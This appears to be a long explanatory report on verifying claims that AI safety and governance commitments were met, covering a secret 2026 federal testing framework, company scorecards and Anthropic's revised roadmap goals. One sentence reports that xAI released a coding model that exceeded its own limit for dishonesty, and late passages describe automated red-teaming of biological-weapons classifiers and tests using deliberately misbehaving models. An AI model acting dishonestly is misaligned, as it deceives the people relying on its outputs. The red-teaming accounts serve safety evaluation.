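The Stanford researchers took security most seriously as an explanation for missing public evidence. Under the 2023 order, agencies had to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, and the Department of Homeland Security released no details. The researchers accepted that publishing the assessments might help an attacker, and added that even naming the agencies that had not finished could reveal which ones were unprepared. So there is plausibly little chance of finding public evidence here, whether or not the agencies did the assessments.

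Public evidence can also be missing because an agency was told not to publish. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). If those reports are right, the absence of published results after that date is almost no evidence that the center has stopped testing models.

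Companies also give agencies information in confidence. The Commerce Department did not reveal what AI developers had told it under the Defense Production Act, some of which would have been useful to their competitors. But confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold what a company said than to withhold whether the department asked. In this case, the researchers concluded from public statements and press reports that the work had at least started.

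Sometimes a checker misses evidence that exists. The researchers found that some agencies had not updated their AI pages in years, and that information could be public but hard to find. If a checker would find only half of the existing evidence, the 80% in the example becomes 40%, and an empty search leaves the chance that the claim is true at about 61% instead of 34%. Checkers can partly guard against this by recording where and when they looked and by asking the agency directly.

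Evidence can also disappear. The government had used AI.gov to collect agencies' documents about earlier AI orders. By February 2024 it was using the site mostly to recruit AI specialists and gather public comments, and the collection was gone. Saving a dated copy of a page protects against this.

These explanations are all legitimate, but an organisation with a real secret can usually still release something. It can confirm that a document exists, give its date and scope, or publish it with the sensitive parts blacked out. Homeland Security could perhaps have said how many agencies had finished their assessments without naming any. Under the U.S. Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, an agency that withholds part of a record must release any part it can reasonably separate, a rule the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has restated.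 The agency may withhold the rest only if it is "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts.

If an agency normally publishes a date and a list of contents for finished work, and could safely have done so here, their absence counts against its claim of completion, even though the contents themselves are secret. This is weaker evidence against an organisation that habitually releases nothing, because it would publish nothing whether or not the work was finished.

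### The 2026 framework for testing AI models

The Trump administration's framework for testing new AI models is a recent example of a completion claim without a public document. On 2 June 2026 the President issued Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". They had the same 60 days to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the order classifies the process for selecting models but not the framework.

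Two days after the 1 August deadline, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, and said of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation from a White House official, also without details. Under Stanford's rule, neither report would be evidence that the framework was complete, because both repeat the White House's claim.

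The missing text is only weak evidence that the framework did not exist. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and nothing in the order required it to. Even a finished framework was therefore unlikely to appear in public, as with the secret security work in the example.

There is other evidence that a text existed. Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that date describes parts of it, citing people briefed on those meetings. They said it excluded open models, which anyone can download and run, and required detailed logs of who used a model during the government's review. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the White House had presented a final copy but had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially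 relying on memory.

A lawsuit produced better evidence. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. The first release, from the White House science office, was 132 pages long, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that officials had blacked out nearly everything. That month the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

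When the government refused the request on 30 October, it had to supply an index describing each record it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, the day before the deadline. The government wrote this description itself, but for a lawsuit in which a judge may examine it, and it fits what the companies remember. A text therefore very probably existed by the deadline.

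It is less clear whether the text was complete. The order called for a process by which developers and the government would determine whether a model was covered, and for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. In August, people briefed on the text told Axios that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks, although its definition of a covered model relied on both. In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to engage the government or who would review their models. These reported gaps are close to the core of what the order asked for. But the sources were anonymous and working from memory, and some of the missing details may be in the classified part.

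The administration's explanations also raise doubts about the word "complete". The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that people defending the secrecy had cited the "evolving nature of the document" as well as national security. This suggests that "complete" may have meant a version good enough to show to companies, although a finished framework can also change later. The government withheld the text partly under Exemption 5, which covers several privileges, including one for deliberations before a decision. If the government is relying on that privilege, it will have to explain how the text could be both finished and part of an unfinished deliberation.

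There is some evidence that officials were putting a review system into practice. The index lists 28 records, almost all emails, in which officials told AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access to a covered model. But the earliest dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework. The emails show that officials were approving early access, but not whether they were following the framework. In September a White House official said that work with industry on implementation was continuing. The official in August had said only that the framework was complete, so the unfinished implementation doesn't prove that claim false.

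Critics mostly asked for part of the text. Protect Democracy wanted the framework's procedures, terms and participants, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations wrote to the President asking for the standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that he might need to withhold some portions (ARI, 2026). Senators writing about restrictions on AI models asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).

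The government says it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. In its letter, it warned of "grave damage to national security" from unauthorised disclosure. That may be true of some passages, but it is harder to believe of all seven pages of the framework. Officials had already shown them to companies, and had told AI firms to expect a public event promoting the framework later in August, according to Semafor. The government also cited Exemption 1, which protects classified information, although the official in August had spoken of the framework as unclassified. It may have classified the text since, or may be relying on the exemption for particular passages. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds, and the government had not released the text.

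An auditor could confidentially check the framework against the order without the government publishing it. Alternatively, the government could release only the section headings and the date of the final version, which would let outsiders see whether the text addressed each subject named in the order. Outsiders still could not judge the quality of the rules, but the official had not claimed that the rules were good.

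## How scorecards grade companies on their pledges

Establishing that one seven-page framework very probably existed took a lawsuit, and nobody can go to that trouble for every promise by every AI company. Groups that want to cover the whole industry instead write one list of criteria, read what the companies have published, and grade each company against the list. A good grade can mean that a company did something, that it described doing it, or only that it promised to.

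### Turning eight commitments into 480 scores

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The White House had never defined what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 short excerpts, two to seven per commitment, and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. The seventh commitment became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

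For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, the researchers looked for evidence in documents the company had published by 31 December 2024. They read model cards, blog posts, policies and research papers, and used an AI search service to find more. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and 0 otherwise. For indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship model, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

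One indicator comes from the promise to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. To score 1, a company had to restrict access to the weights specifically, not just to data or code. OpenAI scored 1 because it had described an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection scored 0 because it had mentioned only data and code, and Cohere scored 0 because it had mentioned only cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. In their note on Google's score, the researchers wrote only that Google limits access to necessary personnel and did not mention weights, so its score of 1 seems inconsistent with Cohere's 0.

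The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off.

A company can score zero for several reasons. On the indicator for detecting insider threats, IBM and Nvidia each scored 0 even though both sell related services to clients, because neither had clearly stated that it used them on its own models. Meta scored 0 because it had announced that it intended to set up a programme but had given no evidence that it had done so. Scale AI scored 0 because the researchers found nothing relevant. Any of the four may have had a working programme, and a company that sells such services quite likely uses them. A yes-or-no indicator also cannot record partial progress, whereas the Stanford team that tracked the 2023 executive order could mark a requirement as "in progress".

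A score of 1 also doesn't always mean the same thing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored 1 for sharing safety information with other companies because the forum exists partly for that purpose. Membership shows that a company has a channel for sharing, but not that it has ever sent anything through it.

### Points for pledges that did not apply

The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%. Half the companies had flagship models that produced neither, and the researchers gave each of those companies all four points by default. Amazon got one default point because its flagship did not produce audio. Palantir got three default points for the security of model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

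Together these defaults make up 36 of the 256 points the companies earned. Leaving them out of both the points earned and the points available lowers the overall result only from 53% to about 50%, but it can change an individual company's score more. Inflection and Stability AI each scored 11 out of 30, or 37%. Stability AI, which makes image models, earned all 11 points through its documents. Inflection earned 7 that way and received 4 by default, so it scored 27% on the 26 indicators that applied to it.

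Default points are defensible for judging whether a company broke its word, since a company that makes no images can't fail to mark them, but they are misleading as a measure of what the company did. Awarding them also requires a judgement about which pledges apply to a company. Meta got no default points for the security pledge, even though that pledge covers only proprietary and unreleased weights and anyone could download Llama 3.3. The researchers could reply that the pledge had applied until Meta released the model.

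Companies could also earn a point while doing something that worked against the pledge. Meta scored 1 for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues add that the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They still gave the point because the commitment was so vague that they chose to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard. This treats all companies alike, and scorers don't have to weigh a partnership against a product decision. But a reader who sees a 1 beside "Protect children" will probably think it rates Meta's overall conduct.

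### Two figures for the security of model weights

The paper contains two averages for model-weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The indicator table settles which is right. Three indicators for 16 companies make 48 possible points, and the table has 11 of them filled:

| Indicator | Companies that scored 1 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for model weights | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir | 5 |
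| Programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic, Palantir | 2 |
| Access limited to relevant staff | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir | 4 |

The scores in the table add up to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, but the abstract reports 17%. Without the three points Palantir received by default, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%, which rounds to 17%. The abstract's figure was probably left over from an earlier round of scoring. The abstract also counts 11 companies with a score of zero, including Palantir, while the table has 10. The text gives Palantir an overall score of 36.7%, or 11 points out of 30, but the table gives it 14.

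The correct average under the paper's rules is 22.9%, though 17% better reflects how much evidence the companies had published. Excluding Palantir gives 8 out of 45, or 18%. All three figures are low, but they measure how much the companies disclosed rather than how secure they are.

### How often the two scorers agreed

Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently before comparing their scores. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which the paper describes as substantial agreement. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because people choosing between only two answers will often agree by chance.

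Suppose that both scorers had answered at random, each saying yes 53% of the time. They would both have said yes in about 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both said no in about 22% (0.47 × 0.47). They would therefore have agreed about half the time without reading a single document. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

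κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Chance alone would produce about 241 matching scores here. The scorers also matched on 122 of the remaining 239, which gives a kappa of about 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is moderate agreement.

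The 53% is an assumption based on the share of yes answers in the final scores. The scorers may have said yes more or less often in the first round. If both had said yes 70% of the time then, kappa would be 0.42.

All the researchers then discussed the 117 disagreements and agreed on a final score for each. This improved the scores, but it would not have caught mistakes that both scorers made. There were about seven disagreements per company, and each indicator is worth just over three percentage points, so the gap between Anthropic on 24 points and Google on 23 means very little. Such disagreements can't explain the 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple.

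Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. They published a reason for every score, with a source wherever they had found one, so a reader who thinks Google should not have received the point for access to weights can look up the reason, change the 1 to a 0 and recalculate the total.

### Letter grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) relies much more on expert judgement. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and outside safety benchmarks. They also sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and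 Mistral did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew. They did not grade each indicator, and the institute set no fixed weights, so one reviewer could give the most weight to audits and another to published thresholds. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can examine the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but can't trace how the reviewers reached a particular grade.

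Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One sentence in the index gives OpenAI a C+, but both tables give it a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also appears to round scores down to the nearest grade, which would make 2.28 a C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

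This rounding makes small changes look important. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), so losing 0.03 of a point lowered its grade to a C. Between the two editions, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious safety incidents and one on military use. OpenAI's lower grade is therefore no evidence that its safety practices got worse. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to attribute to changes in method.

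The panel could consider conduct as well as documents, so it handled contradictions differently from Wang and colleagues. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also called xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding", which fits xAI's release of a coding model that had exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty. The benchmarks add another kind of evidence, since outside researchers designed them and companies cannot improve their results by describing their intentions well.

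For much of what happens inside a company, though, the panel had only the company's account. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. If a company reported a test it had never run, the panel would probably give the company credit unless a journalist or employee had exposed the lie.

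The institute also says it can't assess how companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Instead, it looks at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks. Wang and colleagues had the same problem and gave companies a zero when they disclosed nothing. This pressures companies to publish something, while the institute's approach avoids marking down a company that may have good reasons for secrecy. But a reader of the index could easily miss that a C+ for safety includes no direct assessment of whether someone could steal the model.

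Most of the index is not about promises. One of the 37 indicators tracks the Seoul commitments. Others cover whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, answered the institute's own survey, or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The reviewers criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause development, but a company could keep every promise and still get a C because its promises were too modest.

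### Three narrower checks

The Seoul Commitment Tracker, from The Midas Project, is closer to a test of one specific pledge. It compares each signatory's policy with the Seoul text and, where there is evidence, considers how the company has carried out the policy. In February 2025, the group announced that 10 of the 16 signatories had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found the thresholds for dangerous risks vague and incomplete at every company, including those that had published on time.

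These grades reflect both whether a policy exists and how good it is, while METR lists published policies without grading them. This difference can produce contradictory headlines about the same company. The Midas Project named Meta among the companies that had not met all components of the pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) included Meta among the companies that had "fulfilled their commitments to publish". Both can be right, because publishing a framework was only one part of what Meta had promised.

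Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100%. They gave higher scores for firm, specific commitments than for phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers describe them as an aspirational benchmark, so a low score does not mean a company has broken a promise.

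SaferAI's earlier ratings, from 2024, used all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues used only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and would have had an advantage. They also wanted to know what a company was committed to doing in future. Anthropic's 2022 research described open-ended red-teaming, for example, but an outsider could not tell whether this was a lasting practice or an experiment the company had since dropped.

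Companies rank differently when they are scored only on their frameworks. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, although the Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary wording. G42 came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. That does not make the score wrong, and they published their reasoning for others to check, but an outside scorer would be more convincing for G42.

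The researchers acknowledge that their ratings assess whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could therefore score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The ratings also cannot show whether a company follows its framework, and the researchers give xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as an example.

AISafetyClaims.org, by AI Lab Watch creator Zach Stein-Perlman, examines the conclusions that companies draw from their tests. He reads model cards and assesses whether the published results support the claim that a model is safe to release. His main finding is the title of his post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which implies that they could not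 yet do so. To check that claim, a reader would need to know what result would have shown that a model could give such help. Stein-Perlman objects that companies usually don't explain this, even when the results look strong. He also argues that companies test their models in ways that underestimate their abilities, and share too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

This can expose a bad argument built on correct numbers, but not a false number. The task also got harder in 2025, as Stein-Perlman describes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Companies had been claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, which outsiders can partly test by using the models. Then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say that their best models might have such abilities, and that filters and security would keep those abilities from people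 who would misuse them. Outsiders can test the filters by trying to get past them, but they have little way to test the security.

The table compares the five projects. A scorecard can go out of date quickly because companies release new models and rewrite their policies several times a year.

| Project | What counts as evidence | How current it is | What the checkers ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' own public documents | Evidence to 31 December 2024 | Has the company described doing what it promised? |
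| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks, survey replies | Evidence to 3 June 2026 | How good are the company's safety practices? |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Published policies, with some evidence of practice | Results announced in February 2025 | Is there a policy, and does it meet the Seoul text? |
| SaferAI's ratings | The text of safety frameworks | Paper from December 2025, ratings updated in July 2026 | Does the framework contain specific commitments? |
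| AISafetyClaims.org | Model cards and test reports | Last updated on 1 September 2025 | Do the results support the company's conclusion? |

None of these checkers inspects a company's systems or records. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to testing whether claims are true because it uses benchmarks and journalism, but this works only where a benchmark exists or a reporter has found a source.

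### Whether a high score shows that a company kept its pledge

OpenAI scored three out of three on red-teaming in the study of the White House commitments. The score is evidence that OpenAI kept that pledge, but not proof, because it rests mainly on the company's own account. In the system card for o1, OpenAI described internal and external tests covering every kind of risk that the commitment names. A company that invented detailed test results would be taking a considerable risk, because its employees and outside testers could contradict it.

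The pledge was to test every major new release in scope, but the researchers looked at only one model, o1, and did not judge how thorough the tests were. The score supports the claim that OpenAI published a credible account of red-teaming o1. To show that OpenAI had kept the whole pledge, someone would also have to check its other releases, and would still be relying on the company's word for what happened in each test.

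A point is much stronger evidence that a company kept its promise when the promise was to publish something. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reports, and Anthropic scored 1 on all seven. The researchers could open the documents and see that Anthropic had reported its model's abilities, limits and test results. Those points come close to proving that Anthropic did what it had promised for that model. A point for empowering a trust and safety team is much weaker evidence, because outsiders can't see whether managers listen to the team.

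An overall percentage mixes both kinds of indicator and covers only the promises on the list. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, even though by the end of 2024 it had reportedly broken its pledge of computing power for Superalignment. The score is not wrong, because that pledge was not among the eight commitments. But it is an incomplete measure of how reliably OpenAI keeps its word, since it leaves out one of the company's best-known promises.

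Scorecards are more useful for checking completion claims when the graders compare a company's own account with their criteria, as Wang and colleagues did for several companies. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that material towards public reporting, and gave credit for information sharing only where companies shared something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it encouraged outsiders to report flaws, but had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. The completion is therefore unverified, because the documents don't show whether Salesforce overstated the bounty's coverage or described a true claim badly.

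Scorecard makers have a good answer to the complaint that they measure paperwork. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own disclosures partly because this lets every company control its score by publishing any missing information. They also found that at least one company had met each indicator for the security of weights. Anthropic had disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, which seems unlikely to help anyone steal weights. Other companies could probably publish as much without weakening their security.

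Comparing companies also makes it harder for one to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. There is some evidence from outside AI that pressure from scorecards works. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of a scorecard that has graded telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen interviewed people at companies and civil society groups and found that the scorecard gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use.

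Scorecards can also produce new information. For its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their outside testers and their internal use of models. OpenAI replied that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A statement that OpenAI had tested the model before release could be true and still omit the weeks or months in which its staff used the model without the external test results. No other company disclosed how its external testing related to internal use. OpenAI's openness exposed it to criticism that less forthcoming companies avoided, which is a weakness in any system that depends on voluntary answers.

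Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may also encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. In their system, a company can raise its score by replacing "may" with "will" in a commitment, and it gets the higher score before anyone knows whether it will follow through.

Scorecards could partly fix this problem by reporting separate counts instead of a single percentage. For the security of model weights, the 48 scores by Wang and colleagues would become 8 actions that companies had described, 3 that did not apply, and 37 that nobody could confirm from the documents. None of the 48 shows a broken pledge, though "17%" and "22.9%" both sound like failing grades.

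## How goals change before they are reported as met

A scorecard compares a company with a list of criteria on one date, so it can miss a company that reached its goal partly by rewriting it. Such a company can truthfully report that it met the current version of the goal without having met the version it first announced.

Anthropic changed a goal shortly before reporting it as met in May 2025. Its policy set a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could help people with basic technical training make mass-casualty weapons. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a foreign government. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an update on 14 May also excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Later that month, the company announced that its ASL-3 protections were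 in place. Someone who had read only the earlier version could reasonably have thought this meant protection against a skilled employee stealing a model's weights, but the new wording didn't require that. Anthropic published the change and called it minor. The change may have been sensible, since few companies could stop such an employee.

### Six kinds of change

Suppose a company announces in January that outside testers will attack all four of its models by 30 June, and that it will fix every serious flaw they find. The table shows six ways the company could change that goal.

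| Change | What the company now says | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Later deadline | It will finish by 31 December | The company announces the delay before the deadline and gives a reason, such as testers asking for more time |
| Narrower scope | The testers attacked three models | The company has withdrawn the fourth model |
| Easier test | Its own staff attacked the models | The first test turned out not to measure the danger, and the new one is about as demanding |
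| Activity in place of a result | It has hired the testers and they have started | The company reports this as progress, or only ever promised to start |
| Renamed target | It has completed a "robustness review" | The old name was misleading, and the company still applies the old test |
| Goal retired or removed | It no longer lists the goal | The goal has become pointless or harmful, and the company records how much of it was done |

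Timing matters for all six. A company that changes a goal before it knows the result is less likely to be fitting the goal to the result. But even when a change is well justified, meeting the new goal doesn't mean the company met the old one. Medical researchers call it outcome switching when someone reports a different outcome from the one they registered and doesn't disclose the change.

A company can also extend a deadline after missing it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic volunteered the information. But a company that meets the new limit may be testing half as often as the old one required.

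### What Anthropic's change log records

Changes to the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are unusually easy to check because the company keeps a dated log and an archive of old wording. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one does not break a promise. It does promise to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal simply because the company can't meet it.

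The first four log entries in a May 2026 copy of the roadmap match those in the October version word for word, so there is no sign that Anthropic rewrote them, though a company that hosts its own archive could. In July, Anthropic changed a security deadline from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typo. The May copy supports this explanation over a quiet delay, because it gives 15 September beside the goal but already gives 30 September in the log entry on the same page.

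The table covers three of the less prominent goals.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Later log entry | What a reader can confirm | What rests on Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse how data retention affects safety, and set new goals based on the analysis | 5 May: no new goal | Anthropic announced its decision within the six weeks it had allowed | The quality of the internal report, and that other processes will keep the work moving |
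| Share ambitious policy proposals by 1 July | 8 July: an existing framework fulfils the goal | What the published proposals contain | Very little, though readers may disagree about whether they are ambitious |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | 19 October: goals added for data centres and computing platforms | The date of the additions and the reason given | How many improvements are finished |

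The data retention goal allowed Anthropic from the start to decide against setting a new goal. In its summary, Anthropic said it would set new goals based on the analysis, but in the details it said it would publish a new goal "or announce that we aren't doing so". Its decision in May therefore met the detailed wording but not the summary. A newer goal, due in January 2027, similarly allows Anthropic either to publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or to explain why it decided not to.

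Adding to a goal usually makes it harder to meet, but it can raise the completion rate if most of the added items are already done. Suppose a company has finished 12 of 20 security improvements, or 60%. If it adds 10 more and has already finished 9 of those, the total becomes 21 of 30, or 70%, without any new work. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it said it added the goals because it was building more of its own data centres. But a checker should count the original items separately when the result comes out in 2027.

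### Security research: from starting work to "broadly achieved"

The goal that changed most concerned what Anthropic calls "moonshot" security research, meant to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic promised or reported |
|---|---|
| 19 February | By 1 April it would choose and begin one to three projects and set further goals for them. Each should lead to a working answer to its main questions within six months |
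| 2 April | It had completed the goal by "selecting and beginning work on two projects". It set a deadline of 15 May for Phase 1 of the first and 30 September for a prototype of the second |
| 5 May | It moved the Phase 1 deadline to 30 September |
| 19 October | It believed it had "broadly achieved" both |

The April claim counts an activity as a completed goal, but so did the original wording, which required only that Anthropic choose projects, start them and make further plans. Readers can confirm that Anthropic described two projects and set deadlines for them, but they have only its word that work had begun. The claim becomes misleading when someone counts it alongside finished safeguards. On its policy page that day, Anthropic wrote that it had "achieved two of the goals we had set for our AI safety work". One was the start of these projects, and the other was the internal report on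 data retention. The next two sentences described both accurately, but a scorecard that recorded only "two goals achieved" would omit those descriptions.

The first project was to simulate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security. Phase 1 was only an inventory of the necessary components and a first analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic announced the delay ten days before the deadline. It said it was moving people to more urgent security work and had become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

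This delay looks better for Anthropic when compared with the February wording, which allowed six months from 1 April. The new date was still within that period, which ended on 1 October. In April, Anthropic had also warned that it might give the project lower priority after Phase 1.

In October, Anthropic said it had built prototype environments, made an inventory of the necessary controls and begun putting those controls into production. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". Phase 1 was probably complete under the May wording, and the prototypes went beyond it, but an important part of the February description was missing. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the log, but the label in its archive is "Completed September 30, 2026". Someone who relied on the label would think Anthropic had built a wider simulation than it had.

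Anthropic also has not published how much extreme security would slow its work, which was one of the project's main questions. It said that it was running workloads to test this. It may have good reasons to keep the figure private.

The second project was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to sign a model's output so that people can tell which weights produced it. This would help reveal whether an attacker had altered the model. In October Anthropic reported a working prototype and said it had already caught one harmless fault by signing its internal traffic. It also renamed the work "inference verification", explaining that the aim can be achieved in several ways and that the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

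The new name could cover weaker methods, since a check can be useful without being a proof. A checker should therefore ask whether the prototype meets Anthropic's original description of the goal, from April, which called for "reliably, provably" signing outputs. The log entry doesn't show whether it does. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also lists a research post called "Progress on provable inference for large language models", and a technical account gives outside specialists more to test than a sentence in a log.

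### Red-teaming: the result against the original test

Anthropic reported its red-teaming goal complete almost three months early, after its automated attacker won 23 of 24 comparisons. Anthropic never rewrote the goal, and the archive has only one version of it, from February. However, the test Anthropic ran differed from the original goal.

The most obvious difference is that the test left out chemical weapons. Anthropic compared its attacker with bounties against its biological weapons classifiers, and it may have omitted chemical weapons because it had no recent human results for them. Even then, the chemical part of the goal would still be untested.

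It is less clear whether the test was easier. In February, Anthropic wanted a method that matched "the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants", and it would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Beating the best submission on every question is demanding, since the best of hundreds of people is much stronger than a typical participant. But a group's collective ability also includes the variety of weaknesses it finds. Suppose ten participants each find a different way past a filter, and an automated attacker finds one better than any of theirs. The attacker wins the comparison, but a company that relied on it alone would leave the participants' ten weaknesses open. Anthropic could answer this objection by publishing how many distinct methods each side found.

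The 24 comparisons also provide less evidence than 24 unrelated tests would, because they are 8 questions repeated on 3 generations of classifier. An attacker that is good at one question will probably do well on it against all three generations, so the result is closer to 8 successes than to 24. Succeeding on all 8 is still impressive, but Anthropic did not say how it chose the questions or whether the bounties included others.

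A reader can confirm from the log that Anthropic kept the February wording, finished before its deadline and tested only biological weapons classifiers. Readers have only Anthropic's word for the scores and for the judgement that they meet the "in aggregate" standard. The best-supported conclusion is that Anthropic reported meeting the biological part of its goal, under a reasonable but incomplete reading of the test.

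### The constitution goal: retired after partial completion

Claude's Constitution sets out the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. In February, the company set a goal of making sure by 1 October that its training matched the document. It retired the goal on 19 October. The table compares the main parts of the goal with what Anthropic reported.

| February goal | October report | What a reader can check |
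|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution up to date | Done, and will continue | The public text and its dates, but not the version used in training |
| Regularly review a sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution | Ran the review at first, then stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had missed | Almost nothing about the data or the other checks |
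| Assess Claude's behaviour, including by interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Done, with interpretability evidence in all recent system cards | The published results |
| "Thoroughly" test the arguments that Claude is safe, probably using models deliberately trained to misbehave | Done, but "not as extensively as we had intended" | The tests described in Risk Reports |

Anthropic deserves credit for openly revising the goal in the last row and disclosing the shortfall. It could have called the testing thorough, and few outsiders could have disputed that. It also labelled the goal "retired" rather than "completed". However, it made the revision 18 days after the deadline and did not call the goal missed.

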